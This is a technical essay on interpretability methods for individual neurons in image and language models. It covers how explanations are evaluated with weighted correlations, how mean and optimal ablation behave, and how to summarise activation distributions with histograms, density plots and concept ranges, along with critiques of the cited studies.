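Most of the saving comes from importance sampling. The correlation is the average, over all images, of the product āᵢ · c̄ᵢ, where āᵢ is the neuron's activation and c̄ᵢ the label (concept present or absent), both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For most images the product is close to zero, so a rater's time is better spent on the few where it is large. The best sampling probability is proportional to |āᵢ · c̄ᵢ|. The true labels are unknown before the study, so a model called SigLIP, which estimates how well a text fits an image, supplies a guess.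 The final rule is

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x),

where p is uniform sampling. Each sampled image then receives the weight p(x)/q(x), which undoes the oversampling. The uniform part keeps every weight at or below 5, so no single image can dominate the estimate.

The weights are needed to get the correct correlation. In the rivers example, a researcher might test ten contexts from each group (rivers, money and silent). Without weights, the label "rivers" gets a correlation of 0.94. Counting each river context once, each money context nine times and each silent context 90 times gives the true correlation of 0.71. Any sample that takes equal numbers from each band of activation needs the same correction.

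The other problem is that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. If a concept is present in 1 per cent of images, a rater with that error rate gives about 30 false "yes" answers for every correct one. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses three raters per image and combines their answers with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5 per cent, three "yes" answers out of three give a probability of 66 per cent. Two out of three give only 15 per cent, although a majority vote would count that image as a "yes". The prior can also come from SigLIP. Sampling cut the number of images by a factor of about 13, and combining answers this way cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3, so the total number of ratings fell by a factor of about 40.

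The main study tested explanations from five automatic methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, using 180 images per neuron. Linear Explanations, which can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts but was limited to one concept here, had the highest average correlation, at 0.21. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.15 and INVERT 0.13. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two methods that rely on large language models, scored 0.11 and 0.10. The paper suggests that Linear Explanations did best because it is the only method optimised for the whole range of activations, while the two language-model methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and produce explanations that are too specific.

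The order of the top two methods is uncertain, because the winner takes its labels from SigLIP, which also guided the sampling and supplied the prior. With a uniform prior, which leaves the labels to the human raters, the top two averaged 0.11 and 0.10, and the difference was not statistically significant in either classifier. All the correlations are also low. A correlation of 0.21 explains about 4 per cent of the variance. Some of the shortfall comes from rater error, and some from yes/no labels, which can't reach a correlation of 1 for a neuron with graded responses (a perfect label reached 0.61 in the example with eight tokens). These two causes are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, so single-concept labels probably miss most of what these neurons do.

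An earlier version of the study (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*) includes a fallback for when no model that takes little compute can guess the labels. Sampling in proportion to the squared activation, with a small constant added, was less efficient than the guided version but still much better than uniform sampling. This method needs only the recorded activations, so it should also work for text.

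### A recommended protocol

For a label that someone intends to rely on, the following procedure is affordable and would catch most of the failures above.

1. Write down the claim first, including the activation level that counts as firing and whether it applies before or after the nonlinearity. A label for strong activations only should say so.
2. Test on documents that played no part in writing the label or computing any averages.
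3. Sample silent contexts and every band of non-zero activation, and record each context's probability of selection. Add a separate set of sentences containing things that the label names, chosen without looking at the activations.
4. Collect predictions from a model or from people who can't see the activations. Ask for a predicted strength where the label allows one. With human raters, use at least three per item and estimate their error rate on items with known answers.
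5. Report the weighted correlation, together with precision and recall at the stated threshold and the accuracy within each band. If the predicted strengths are in the neuron's own units, add the variance explained without rescaling.
6. Score two competitors on the same sample: a token lookup table from other documents, and the label of a randomly chosen neuron. A label that loses to the table adds nothing about context that improves its predictions.
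7. Delete half of the positive predictions at random and recompute the score, then restore them and add an equal number of false ones. If the score hardly moves in either case, the sample is too small or the score is the wrong one.
8. Resample whole documents to get an interval around each number.
9. Treat any statement about what the network uses the neuron for as a separate claim, and test it by changing the neuron's activation.

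## Replacing a neuron's activation with its average

If a neuron's average activation on a token captures everything that matters about the neuron, a researcher can replace the real activation with that average, run the rest of the network as usual, and get the same output. Researchers call this replacement mean ablation ("ablation" means removing a part to see what changes). They mostly use it to find out how much a network depends on a component, but it can also test whether a summary is sufficient.

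The output can stay unchanged even if the average is a poor substitute, because the later layers may not use the neuron on those inputs, or other neurons may carry the same signal. It helps to run the experiment twice, once with each token's own average and once with the overall mean. If only the overall mean changes the output, the lookup table of token averages contains information that the later layers use. If neither changes it, we learn nothing about the table, and replacing a group of similar neurons at once may be more informative.

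### What each replacement tests

Researchers use several replacement values, which answer different questions:

| Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What changes if the neuron contributes nothing? |
| Overall mean | What changes if the neuron stays at its average level whatever the input? |
| Conditional mean | Is it enough to know the token (or class, or position)? |
| Value from another input | What changes if the activation is realistic but belongs to the wrong input? |
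| Most common value | What changes if the neuron stays at its resting level? |
| Optimised constant | How well could the network do without any information from this neuron? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement a total ablation if it doesn't depend on the input. The conditional mean is the only replacement in the table that isn't a total ablation, because it changes with the token. It can therefore do better than any constant, and the amount by which it does better is the evidence for a lookup table.

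### When the average is a safe substitute

Suppose a later quantity is y = w·a + b, where w is a fixed weight and b collects everything that doesn't depend on this neuron. Then

E[y | c] = w·E[a | c] + E[b | c],

so putting the conditional mean in place of a leaves the average of y exactly right. Single values of y are off by w·(a − E[a | c]), and their mean squared error is w²·Var(a | c). In the running example, the neuron outputs 5 on one A in five and 0 on the others. With w = 2 and b = 0, y is really 10 on one A in five and 0 on the rest, but 2 on every A after the replacement. The average of 2 is correct, every single value is wrong, and the mean squared error is 16.

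Li and Janson show that the mean is also the best constant to replace a component with, as measured by squared distance from the original output, if the output is linear in the component and its coefficients are independent of the component's value.

Transformers only partly meet this condition. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers read. That step is linear. For a neuron in the last layer, only a normalisation step and one more fixed matrix follow before the scores for the next token, so its average is fairly safe for claims about average scores. It is less safe for claims about probabilities, because converting scores to probabilities is not linear. For a neuron in an early layer, many thresholds and multiplications come before the scores.

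### Thresholds

Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a − 3), so it responds only to activations above 3. On A, it outputs 2 when the neuron outputs 5 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.4. If we replace the activation with its mean of 1, the unit always outputs 0.

The error arises because applying a function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging the function's outputs. For a ReLU unit, the value computed from the mean never exceeds the true average, and the two are equal if all the activations lie on the same side of the threshold. For example, max(0, a + 1) has an average of 2 on A, and applying it to the mean of a also gives 2. For a smooth function f, the true average minus the value computed from the mean is roughly half the variance of a times the second derivative of f at the mean, so the variances stored with a lookup table indicate where to expect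 large errors.

The other replacements also fail on this unit, in different ways:

| Replacement on A | Value | Later unit's average output | Mean squared error on single A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real activation) | 5 or 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Zero, or most common value | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Overall mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional mean | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value from another A | 5 or 0 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
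| Constant optimised for A | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The conditional mean does no better here than replacing the activation with zero. A value taken from another occurrence of A gives the right average but puts many of the 5s on the wrong occurrences, so it has the largest error on single cases. The constant 3.4 has the smallest error of any replacement in the table, but the neuron never outputs 3.4, so it would be useless as a description of the neuron.

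### Products

Take two signals that are both 2 or both 0, equally often. Their product is 4 or 0 and averages 2. Each signal averages 1, so the product of the averages is 1. The difference is their covariance:

E[xy] = E[x]·E[y] + Cov(x, y).

If two signals are each 0 half the time and 2 half the time, each averages 1. If one is 2 exactly when the other is 0, their product is always 0, but the product of their averages is still 1. Replacing only one signal with its average also loses the covariance, because 1 times the other signal still averages 1.

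Multiplication is common in current models. A gated neuron outputs Swish(x_gate)·x_in, and an earlier neuron can contribute to both x_gate and x_in. If both equal the running neuron's activation, the gated neuron outputs about 24.8 on one A in five and 0 on the rest, an average of about 5. If we replace the activation with its mean of 1, the gated neuron outputs 0.73 every time. Attention heads also multiply content by weights that vary with the text, so their average contribution generally differs from the average weight times the average content.

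### Replacement values for attention neurons

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared ways of replacing a neuron's activation in three language models and an image classifier, ViT. Its "neurons" are the components of an attention head's output before the head's last weight matrix. No ReLU follows, so their values can be negative as well as positive.

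Pochinkov and colleagues report that most of these neurons have a roughly bell-shaped or double-exponential distribution around zero. They don't say how large the minority of exceptions is, but they show one neuron in RoBERTa with two peaks, neither at zero. They propose peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that relevant features move a neuron away from a resting level, so using any other constant adds noise as well as removing information.

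They replaced randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10 per cent and repeated this with three random seeds. These are the percentages of correct top predictions with half of the attention neurons replaced:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Most common value | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
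| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Value from another input (best variant) | 29.90 | 27.01 | 24.83 | 39.29 |

The most common value beats the mean by 1.5 to 2.2 points in the language models, but the gap is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty only in Mistral. With 90 per cent replaced, the order in RoBERTa reverses, with zero scoring 11.20, the mean 10.46 and the most common value 6.37.

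We should expect such small differences when most neurons are symmetric around zero, because the three constants are then nearly equal. The study doesn't give separate results for the two-peaked neurons, where the choice matters more. If a neuron has equal peaks at −2 and 3, its mean is 0.5, which it rarely outputs, while its most common value is at one of the peaks and is wrong about half the time. We also can't tell from these results which constant is best for MLP neurons, whose activations are often strongly skewed.

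The replacement activations in the last row may be unusual for ordinary inputs, because Pochinkov and colleagues took them from random characters, random tokens, text that OPT had generated, or random pixels. But the method would have some disadvantage even with typical activations. If the later computation is linear, replacing an activation with the neuron's mean gives an expected squared error proportional to the neuron's variance, and replacing it with an independently drawn value gives twice that error.

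### Optimised constants

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state it never encountered in training. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, a sensible output would be 50 per cent for each label. If the component is given its value from the other input, the classifier assigns 100 per cent to the wrong label, and the loss (here the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original prediction) is infinite.

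To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X, a) its output with the component set to a, and L the loss. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss. A randomly drawn replacement has the average loss of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

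Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They replaced one whole attention head or MLP block at a time, 156 in all. Replacing a component with zero caused an average loss of 0.0584, compared with 0.0559 for values from another prompt, 0.0405 for the mean and 0.0035 for the optimised constant. The means and optimised constants were computed separately for each token position. For the median component, the optimised constant caused a third as much loss as the mean. By their argument, the other two thirds is due entirely to spoofing, because the optimised constant avoids it while carrying no more information about the input than the mean does.

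A large change under mean ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component carries much information. This matters less for someone testing a lookup table, because an average that disrupts the later layers is a poor substitute even if the component carries little information. The gain from adjusting the constant may be smaller for single neurons than for these components, because a head's constant is a vector with many numbers to adjust, while a neuron's is a single number.

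Li and Janson also propose, but do not test, an extension that uses several constants and assigns each input the one that gives the lowest loss. If a few constants are enough, the component is in effect sorting inputs into a few classes. For the neuron in the running example, the constants 0 and 5 would reproduce every output. Interventions that act only within one activation range are based on a similar idea.

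### Replacing everything outside a circuit

Mean ablation is still in use as a sufficiency test for groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for a small set of neurons (a circuit) that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form after phrases like "The athlete that the managers". They replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean and calculated

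faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

Each m is the right verb form's score minus the wrong one's, averaged over sentences. "Nothing" means all the neurons are set to their means. About 200 MLP neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for a faithfulness close to 1. Replacing only those neurons' activations with their means removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right form.

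For this task, the averages of the remaining neurons do almost as well as their real activations. But the sentences follow a few templates and, judging by the notation, the averages come from the same kind of sentence. These averages already contain whatever the sentences have in common, so they may be much better substitutes than averages over general text. The formula also compares average scores, so scores too high on some sentences can cancel scores too low on others. A loss calculated on each input, like Li and Janson's, prevents this.

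### Carrying more than the mean forward

Averages give wrong results at thresholds and products because they leave out the spread and the covariances, so an obvious repair is to carry those forward too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes how to estimate a calculation's average output this way, without running any inputs through it. The paper considers calculations built from additions and multiplications, with independent inputs that follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

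The simplest version tracks only means, adding them at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. For a standard normal z, this gives an average of 0 for z², but the true value is 1. Tracking covariances as well makes the mean of a product exact, provided that the tracked values are right. For the two signals above, it gives 1·1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of that product with a third quantity is harder to compute because it depends on how the two signals and the third quantity vary together. Christiano and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the three are jointly normal.

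The general version tracks cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it, such as skew. The method treats any cumulant it doesn't track as zero. On token A the running neuron has a mean of 1, a variance of 4 and a third cumulant of 12. Estimates of the average of max(0, a − 3) then improve as follows:

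| Carried forward | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean only | 0 |
| Mean and variance | 0.17 |
| Mean, variance and third cumulant | 0.29 |
| True value | 0.40 |

Tracking some covariances as well as averages does not always improve an estimate. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z, but we have not tracked the covariance of X with Z. If we set that covariance to zero, we estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an unsolved defect of the method.

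A refined version, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), updates the cumulants at each weight matrix and uses a truncated series to approximate the effect of each activation function. On random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the paper's best algorithms beat random sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

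These results rely on random weights, which keep activations close to a normal distribution. The Alignment Research Center explains that in a trained network, particular higher-order deviations can become much more important, and the method does not yet include a way to identify which ones to track. Anyone studying a trained network can avoid this problem by running real inputs and recording the later unit's output. For the unit max(0, a − 3), averaging those outputs gives 0.4 on A without any assumption about the distribution of a.

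## Summaries that keep the distribution of activations

A researcher who wants to know how often a neuron fires, or whether its activations fall into separate groups, has to store more than the mean. The options range from one extra number per token to a plot of every activation.

### From firing frequency to histograms

The simplest addition is to store how often the neuron fires, along with the mean of its non-zero activations. On token A, the neuron in the running example fires 20 per cent of the time and averages 5 when it does. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages on individual units found in language models, gives the firing frequency as a percentage. For one sparse-autoencoder unit it is 0.017 per cent. The page lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so this would be about 535 tokens out of 3.1 million.

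These two numbers completely describe how the neuron in our running example responds to A, but only because it always fires at the same strength. Another neuron might also fire on one A in five, but output 1 on half of those occasions and 9 on the other half. It has the same frequency and the same mean when active, but its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) over all A's is 2.7, compared with 2 for the first neuron.

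The standard deviation doesn't show on which side of the mean the unusual values lie. A neuron that outputs 2 on 80 per cent of A's and −3 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, just like the running neuron. Skewness tells them apart:

skewness = E[(a − m)³] / sd³.

Here m is the mean and sd is the standard deviation. The cube keeps the sign of each deviation, so the skewness is 1.5 for the running neuron and −1.5 for its mirror image. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead, E[(a − m)⁴] / sd⁴, and is large when rare extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution (a bell curve) has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A kurtosis near 3 is only weak evidence that a distribution is normal, since the running neuron has a kurtosis of 3.25 on A even though it has only two output values.

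Both measures also depend heavily on a few extreme values. If 9,999 activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, adding one activation of 30 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 71.

Quantiles are more robust. The 90 per cent quantile is the value that 90 per cent of the activations don't exceed, and one outlier hardly moves it. For the running neuron on A it is 5. The three quantiles that people report most often, at 25, 50 (the median) and 75 per cent, are all 0 here, as they would be for a neuron that never fires. For rarely active neurons, quantiles such as 99 and 99.9 per cent are more useful.

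A histogram counts how many activations fall into each of several bins. For the neuron in the running example, 80 per cent of cases fall in the bin containing 0 and 20 per cent in the bin containing 5. Zero should have its own bin so that silent cases aren't counted with weakly active ones. A histogram also keeps the middle of the range, which lists of top examples omit. The middle can matter a great deal, since Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect.

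### Storage

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a table with one mean per neuron and token contains about 15 billion numbers, or 62 gigabytes at four bytes each. Adding the standard deviations doubles the size. A ten-bin histogram for every entry takes ten times the space of the means, about 620 gigabytes. Storing every activation on a corpus of 100 million tokens would take about 31 trillion numbers, 200 times as many as the histograms.

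Most of these summaries are easy to compute. The first four moments need only running sums of a, a², a³ and a⁴, and a histogram with bins chosen in advance needs only a counter for each bin. Exact quantiles require the sorted values, but a histogram with narrow bins approximates them well.

Few projects need a histogram for every token. One histogram per neuron, over the whole corpus, adds 3 million numbers to the table of means. Histograms for 50 selected tokens per neuron add another 154 million, or 1 per cent of the table's size. These could be the tokens with the highest means and those that contribute most to the variance within tokens. For a token that occurs fewer than ten times, the raw activations take less space than a ten-bin histogram.

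### Plots of every activation

Researchers have inferred a neuron's function from its distribution of activations since at least 1995, when Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues published *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They trained a small network to judge logical arguments. Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes the method in detail. After training, the researchers presented all 576 arguments again and recorded the activation of each of the ten hidden units. For each unit they drew a plot with one dot per argument, placed horizontally by activation and vertically at random so that dots with similar values didn't hide each other. In many plots the dots formed separate bands. The researchers then looked in each band for "definite features", which were input properties that stayed constant within the band, or pairs of properties that always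 agreed or always differed there.

Hidden unit 8 had three bands:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | The connective is "if … then" |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | The connective is "not both … and" |

The overall mean of this unit is 0.32, far from all three bands. Conditional means for each connective would describe the unit very well, but a researcher would first have to guess that the connective was the right property to condition on. With the plot, a researcher can notice the grouping before having a hypothesis. A list of top examples would contain only "not both" arguments, so it wouldn't show that the unit's activation also differs between "or" and "if … then".

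Most units were harder to interpret. For 456 arguments, hidden unit 3's activation fell in a band near zero that had no definite features. Berkeley reports that such bands were common and contained the inputs that the unit's other bands were not sensitive to.

Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, applied the method to a network with four hidden units that classified 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms as edible or not. The bands again had definite features, but the lists of features could be very long. One band's description covers gill attachment, gill size, stalk shape, several colours, odour, spore print and habitat, with different conditions for bruised and unbruised mushrooms. One high band contained both edible and poisonous mushrooms, which the network could separate only by combining two units. Low activity was also informative, since 97 per cent of the edible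 mushrooms fell into the lowest band of all four units.

Bands this clear are unlikely in current models. Both networks used "value units", whose activation function is a bell curve instead of the usual S-shape, and Dawson and Medler mention that networks with the standard function did not typically show bands. The inputs were also short lists of fixed properties, far less varied than ordinary text.

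The plots are still useful without bands. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used them to compare whole distributions in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, the study of the butterfly unit, and credited the 1995 paper with the technique. They call a unit localist if its activations for one class are all higher than those for every other input, which is easy to see on the plot. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, a guide to software for such plots, notes that one can also plot the value before the activation function. This helps with value units, whose bell-shaped activation function gives the same output for two different inputs, one on each side of its peak.

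### One range for each concept

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose a much more compact summary for language models. The paper appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. Their method, NeuronLens, stores a neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ for each concept and assigns the concept the activation range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ].

The constant τ sets the width of the range. With the main setting of 2.5, the range contains 98.8 per cent of a normal distribution. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, could have a separate range for each.

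The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B without further training, and versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned for classification. The concepts were the classes of five labelled datasets: film reviews (IMDB and SST2, two classes each), emotions (six), news articles (AG-News, four) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia-14, fourteen). A "neuron" in this study is one component of the hidden vector in the penultimate layer. Each text contributes only one activation per neuron. For GPT-2 and Llama, this activation comes from the last token, just before the model outputs the class.

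Haider and colleagues ranked the neurons for each class by their mean absolute activation and called a neuron polysemantic if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for more than one class. In GPT-2 on IMDB, more than 60 per cent of the top neurons were the same for positive and negative reviews. This overlap isn't good evidence of polysemanticity, because a neuron that outputs about −10 on every text would rank highly for every class without responding to any of them.

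### How close to normal the activations are

If a neuron's activations for a concept follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), their mean and standard deviation describe them completely, so a histogram is unnecessary. Haider and colleagues tested whether activations are normal using skewness, kurtosis and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest difference between the share of activations below a given value and the share that a normal distribution would have below it. They counted a neuron as practically normal if the distance was at most 0.1. On the five datasets, 91 to 100 per cent of Llama's neurons and 94 to 100 per cent of GPT-2's met this threshold. Average skewness was almost exactly 0, and average kurtosis was between 3.0 and 4.0.

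The average skewness means little, because strongly positive and strongly negative values cancel out. The distance is better evidence, since it applies to each neuron separately. It would reject the running neuron on A, whose distance is 0.49. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient. Haider and colleagues argue that disconnected groups of activations would have lowered the share of neurons that pass. Two examples suggest otherwise:

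- If half of the activations follow a bell curve around −2 and half follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the plot has two obvious peaks. The distance is 0.099, so the neuron passes.
- If 99 per cent of the activations follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1 per cent follow one around 10, the distance is 0.095. This neuron passes too, although its rare strong activations are exactly what an interpretability researcher would want to find.

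The second neuron would have a kurtosis of about 27, so the low averages suggest that such neurons are uncommon in these data but don't rule them out. A histogram for each neuron would show whether there are any.

### How much the ranges overlap

Even with perfectly normal activations, the ranges of two concepts can overlap. Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 0 for one concept and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The first concept's range then contains the following shares:

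| τ | Of the first concept | Of the second concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 69% |

A wide range contains most of its own concept's activations but also many of the other concept's. With τ at 2.5, the range contains less than 5 per cent of the second concept's activations only if the two means are more than four standard deviations apart.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited. Their own figures support this for BERT but not for Llama. They compared pairs of concepts using the AUROC, the probability that a random activation from the concept with the higher values exceeds a random one from the other. These are the shares of pairs with little and with much overlap:

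| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 26% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 50% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 48% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 76% |
| Llama | AG-News | 18% | 56% |

The counts may include low-ranked neurons, which overlap more than high-ranked ones in the paper's plots. But even the lowest category allows a lot of overlap between ranges. If the percentage is 2·(1 − AUROC), a natural conversion, the concepts with means 0 and 2 overlap by 16 per cent. They count as well separated, although the first concept's range contains 69 per cent of the second's activations.

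In their limitations section, Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions partly overlap and that the method can't fully separate the concepts. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) goes further and cites earlier work in which a neuron's categories overlapped across segments of its activations.

### Erasing a concept

Haider and colleagues then tested whether the ranges are useful for changing a model's behaviour. They chose a target class and took the neurons that ranked highest for it, 30 per cent of them in Llama and 50 per cent in the other models. In one condition they set these neurons to zero on every text. In the other they set a neuron to zero only when its activation was inside the target's range. Ideally, the model would stop recognising the target class and still recognise the others. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

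| Model | Dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT | Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
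| Llama | AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama | Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The range-only version damages the target class almost as much and the other classes less. The paper's introduction reports a reduction in side effects of up to 25 percentage points and gives a figure of 14 for Llama. The second figure doesn't match the table, where the largest reduction, 24.9 points, is Llama's on DBPedia-14, and 13.9 is GPT-2's on the same dataset.

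Erasing one class of DBPedia-14 from Llama with the range-only version still lowers accuracy on the other thirteen from 100 to about 34 per cent. The advantage of ranges over whole neurons also depends on the measure and the layer. On AG-News, the average probability GPT-2 gave to the correct class on other texts fell by 22 points with ranges and 16 with whole neurons. In a separate test on the tenth of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy on the other emotions fell by an average of 23 points with ranges and 14 with whole neurons.

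Intervening on ranges of activation harmed general ability less than intervening on whole neurons. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole neurons. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed with ranges and fell by up to 2 points with whole neurons.

These results are weaker evidence for concept-specific ranges than they seem, because the range-only version always sets fewer activations to zero. In the example with means of 0 and 2, it changes 69 per cent of the second concept's activations, while the whole-neuron version changes all of them. Side effects could therefore shrink even if the concepts overlap heavily. A fairer comparison would set the same neurons to zero on the same share of other texts, chosen at random, but the paper reports no such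 control. The differences between datasets give the ranges some indirect support. In both GPT-2 and Llama, the reduction in side effects was largest on DBPedia-14, where the concepts overlap least, and smallest on Emotions. But less overlap also means fewer changed activations, so a random control could rank the datasets in the same order.

A test of different range widths on GPT-2 is also inconclusive. Accuracy on the target class fell as τ rose to about 2.4, then levelled off near 60 per cent. Any roughly bell-shaped distribution should produce this pattern, because a range that wide already contains 98 per cent of the target's activations.

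Haider and colleagues also tried gentler replacements, including adaptive dampening, which sets an activation at the centre of the range to zero and multiplies one at the edge by 0.5, with a gradual change in between. On Llama and DBPedia-14, this reduced accuracy by an average of 69 points on the target class and 19 on the others. Both effects are much smaller than in the table. On AG-News, replacing whole neurons with their mean on Wikipedia text raised Llama's perplexity by 21 to 23 points, compared with about 6 when they were replaced with zero, even though a mean is usually the safer substitute.

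### Neurons that are usually zero

A component of the hidden vector is a sum of contributions from many neurons and attention heads, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. An MLP neuron with ReLU differs because its activation is often exactly zero. Even before the nonlinearity, the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues singled out had mostly low values, with occasional high ones. The finding that activations are near-normal therefore doesn't carry over to neurons in the sense that most single-unit studies use.

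The range formula can fail completely on such neurons. For the running neuron on A, τ = 1 gives a range from −1 to 3, which contains all the silent cases and none of the active ones. With τ = 2.5 the range runs from −4 to 6 and contains everything, including every activation on B. More generally, suppose a neuron fires at a fixed strength v on a fraction p of a concept's cases. The upper end of its range is

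v·[p + τ·√(p(1 − p))].

With τ = 2.5, the upper end of the range is below v whenever p is less than about 14 per cent, so the range leaves out every case in which the neuron fires. A better summary for such neurons would store the firing frequency separately and calculate the range from non-zero activations only.

Haider and colleagues applied ranges to sparse-autoencoder units, which are usually zero, in the model Gemma-2-2B. They used only units that were active on at least 10 per cent of a class's texts. With the larger of two autoencoders, setting units to zero entirely lowered accuracy on other classes by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2. Setting them to zero only when their activations fell within the range lowered accuracy by 9.8 points and raised perplexity by 0.3. These results are encouraging for the intervention, but the experiment didn't test whether the activations are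 normally distributed, and it lacked the same control.

### From labelled classes to open text

Labelled classes are an unusually easy case for ranges. Every text has exactly one label, and for GPT-2 and Llama the activation is taken just before the model names the class. The hidden vector at that point has to distinguish the classes for the model to answer correctly. For Llama, Haider and colleagues also describe keeping only texts that the model had classified correctly, which would make the classes look more separate.

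Ordinary text rarely divides so neatly. In the paper's examples, articles about computer chips activated one Llama neuron near the centre of its science and technology range, and technology articles about prices and share trading activated it near the upper end. The paper presents this as a gradual change of meaning along the range, but it could equally mean that the categories themselves overlap. The evidence is also thin, because the interpretations came from a language model that was given ten texts per position and knew the labels and the positions in the range.

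If a concept is rare, most activations inside its range can come from texts without the concept, as with the butterfly unit. Suppose the first concept in the example above occurs in one text in a hundred, and all other texts have activations around 2. With τ = 2.5, only 1.4 per cent of the activations inside the concept's range would come from texts that contain it.

In a set of experiments closer to ordinary text, Haider and colleagues collected 500 passages for each of several small concepts, such as pronouns, brackets and final punctuation, and erased Llama's ability to predict one of them as the next token. For "they", the range-only version reduced accuracy by 61 points on the target and 9 on other pronouns, compared with 50 and 40 for whole neurons. For the question mark, the reductions were 89 and 9 points, compared with 94 and 23. Side effects were much smaller than on the labelled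 datasets. But each of these concepts is defined by the model's next output, so we can't tell from these results whether a theme that runs through a passage would have its own range.

### Choosing a summary

The right summary depends on the question. The last column gives the result for the running neuron on A.

| Summary | Question it answers | Running neuron on A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | What is the best single guess under squared error? | 1 |
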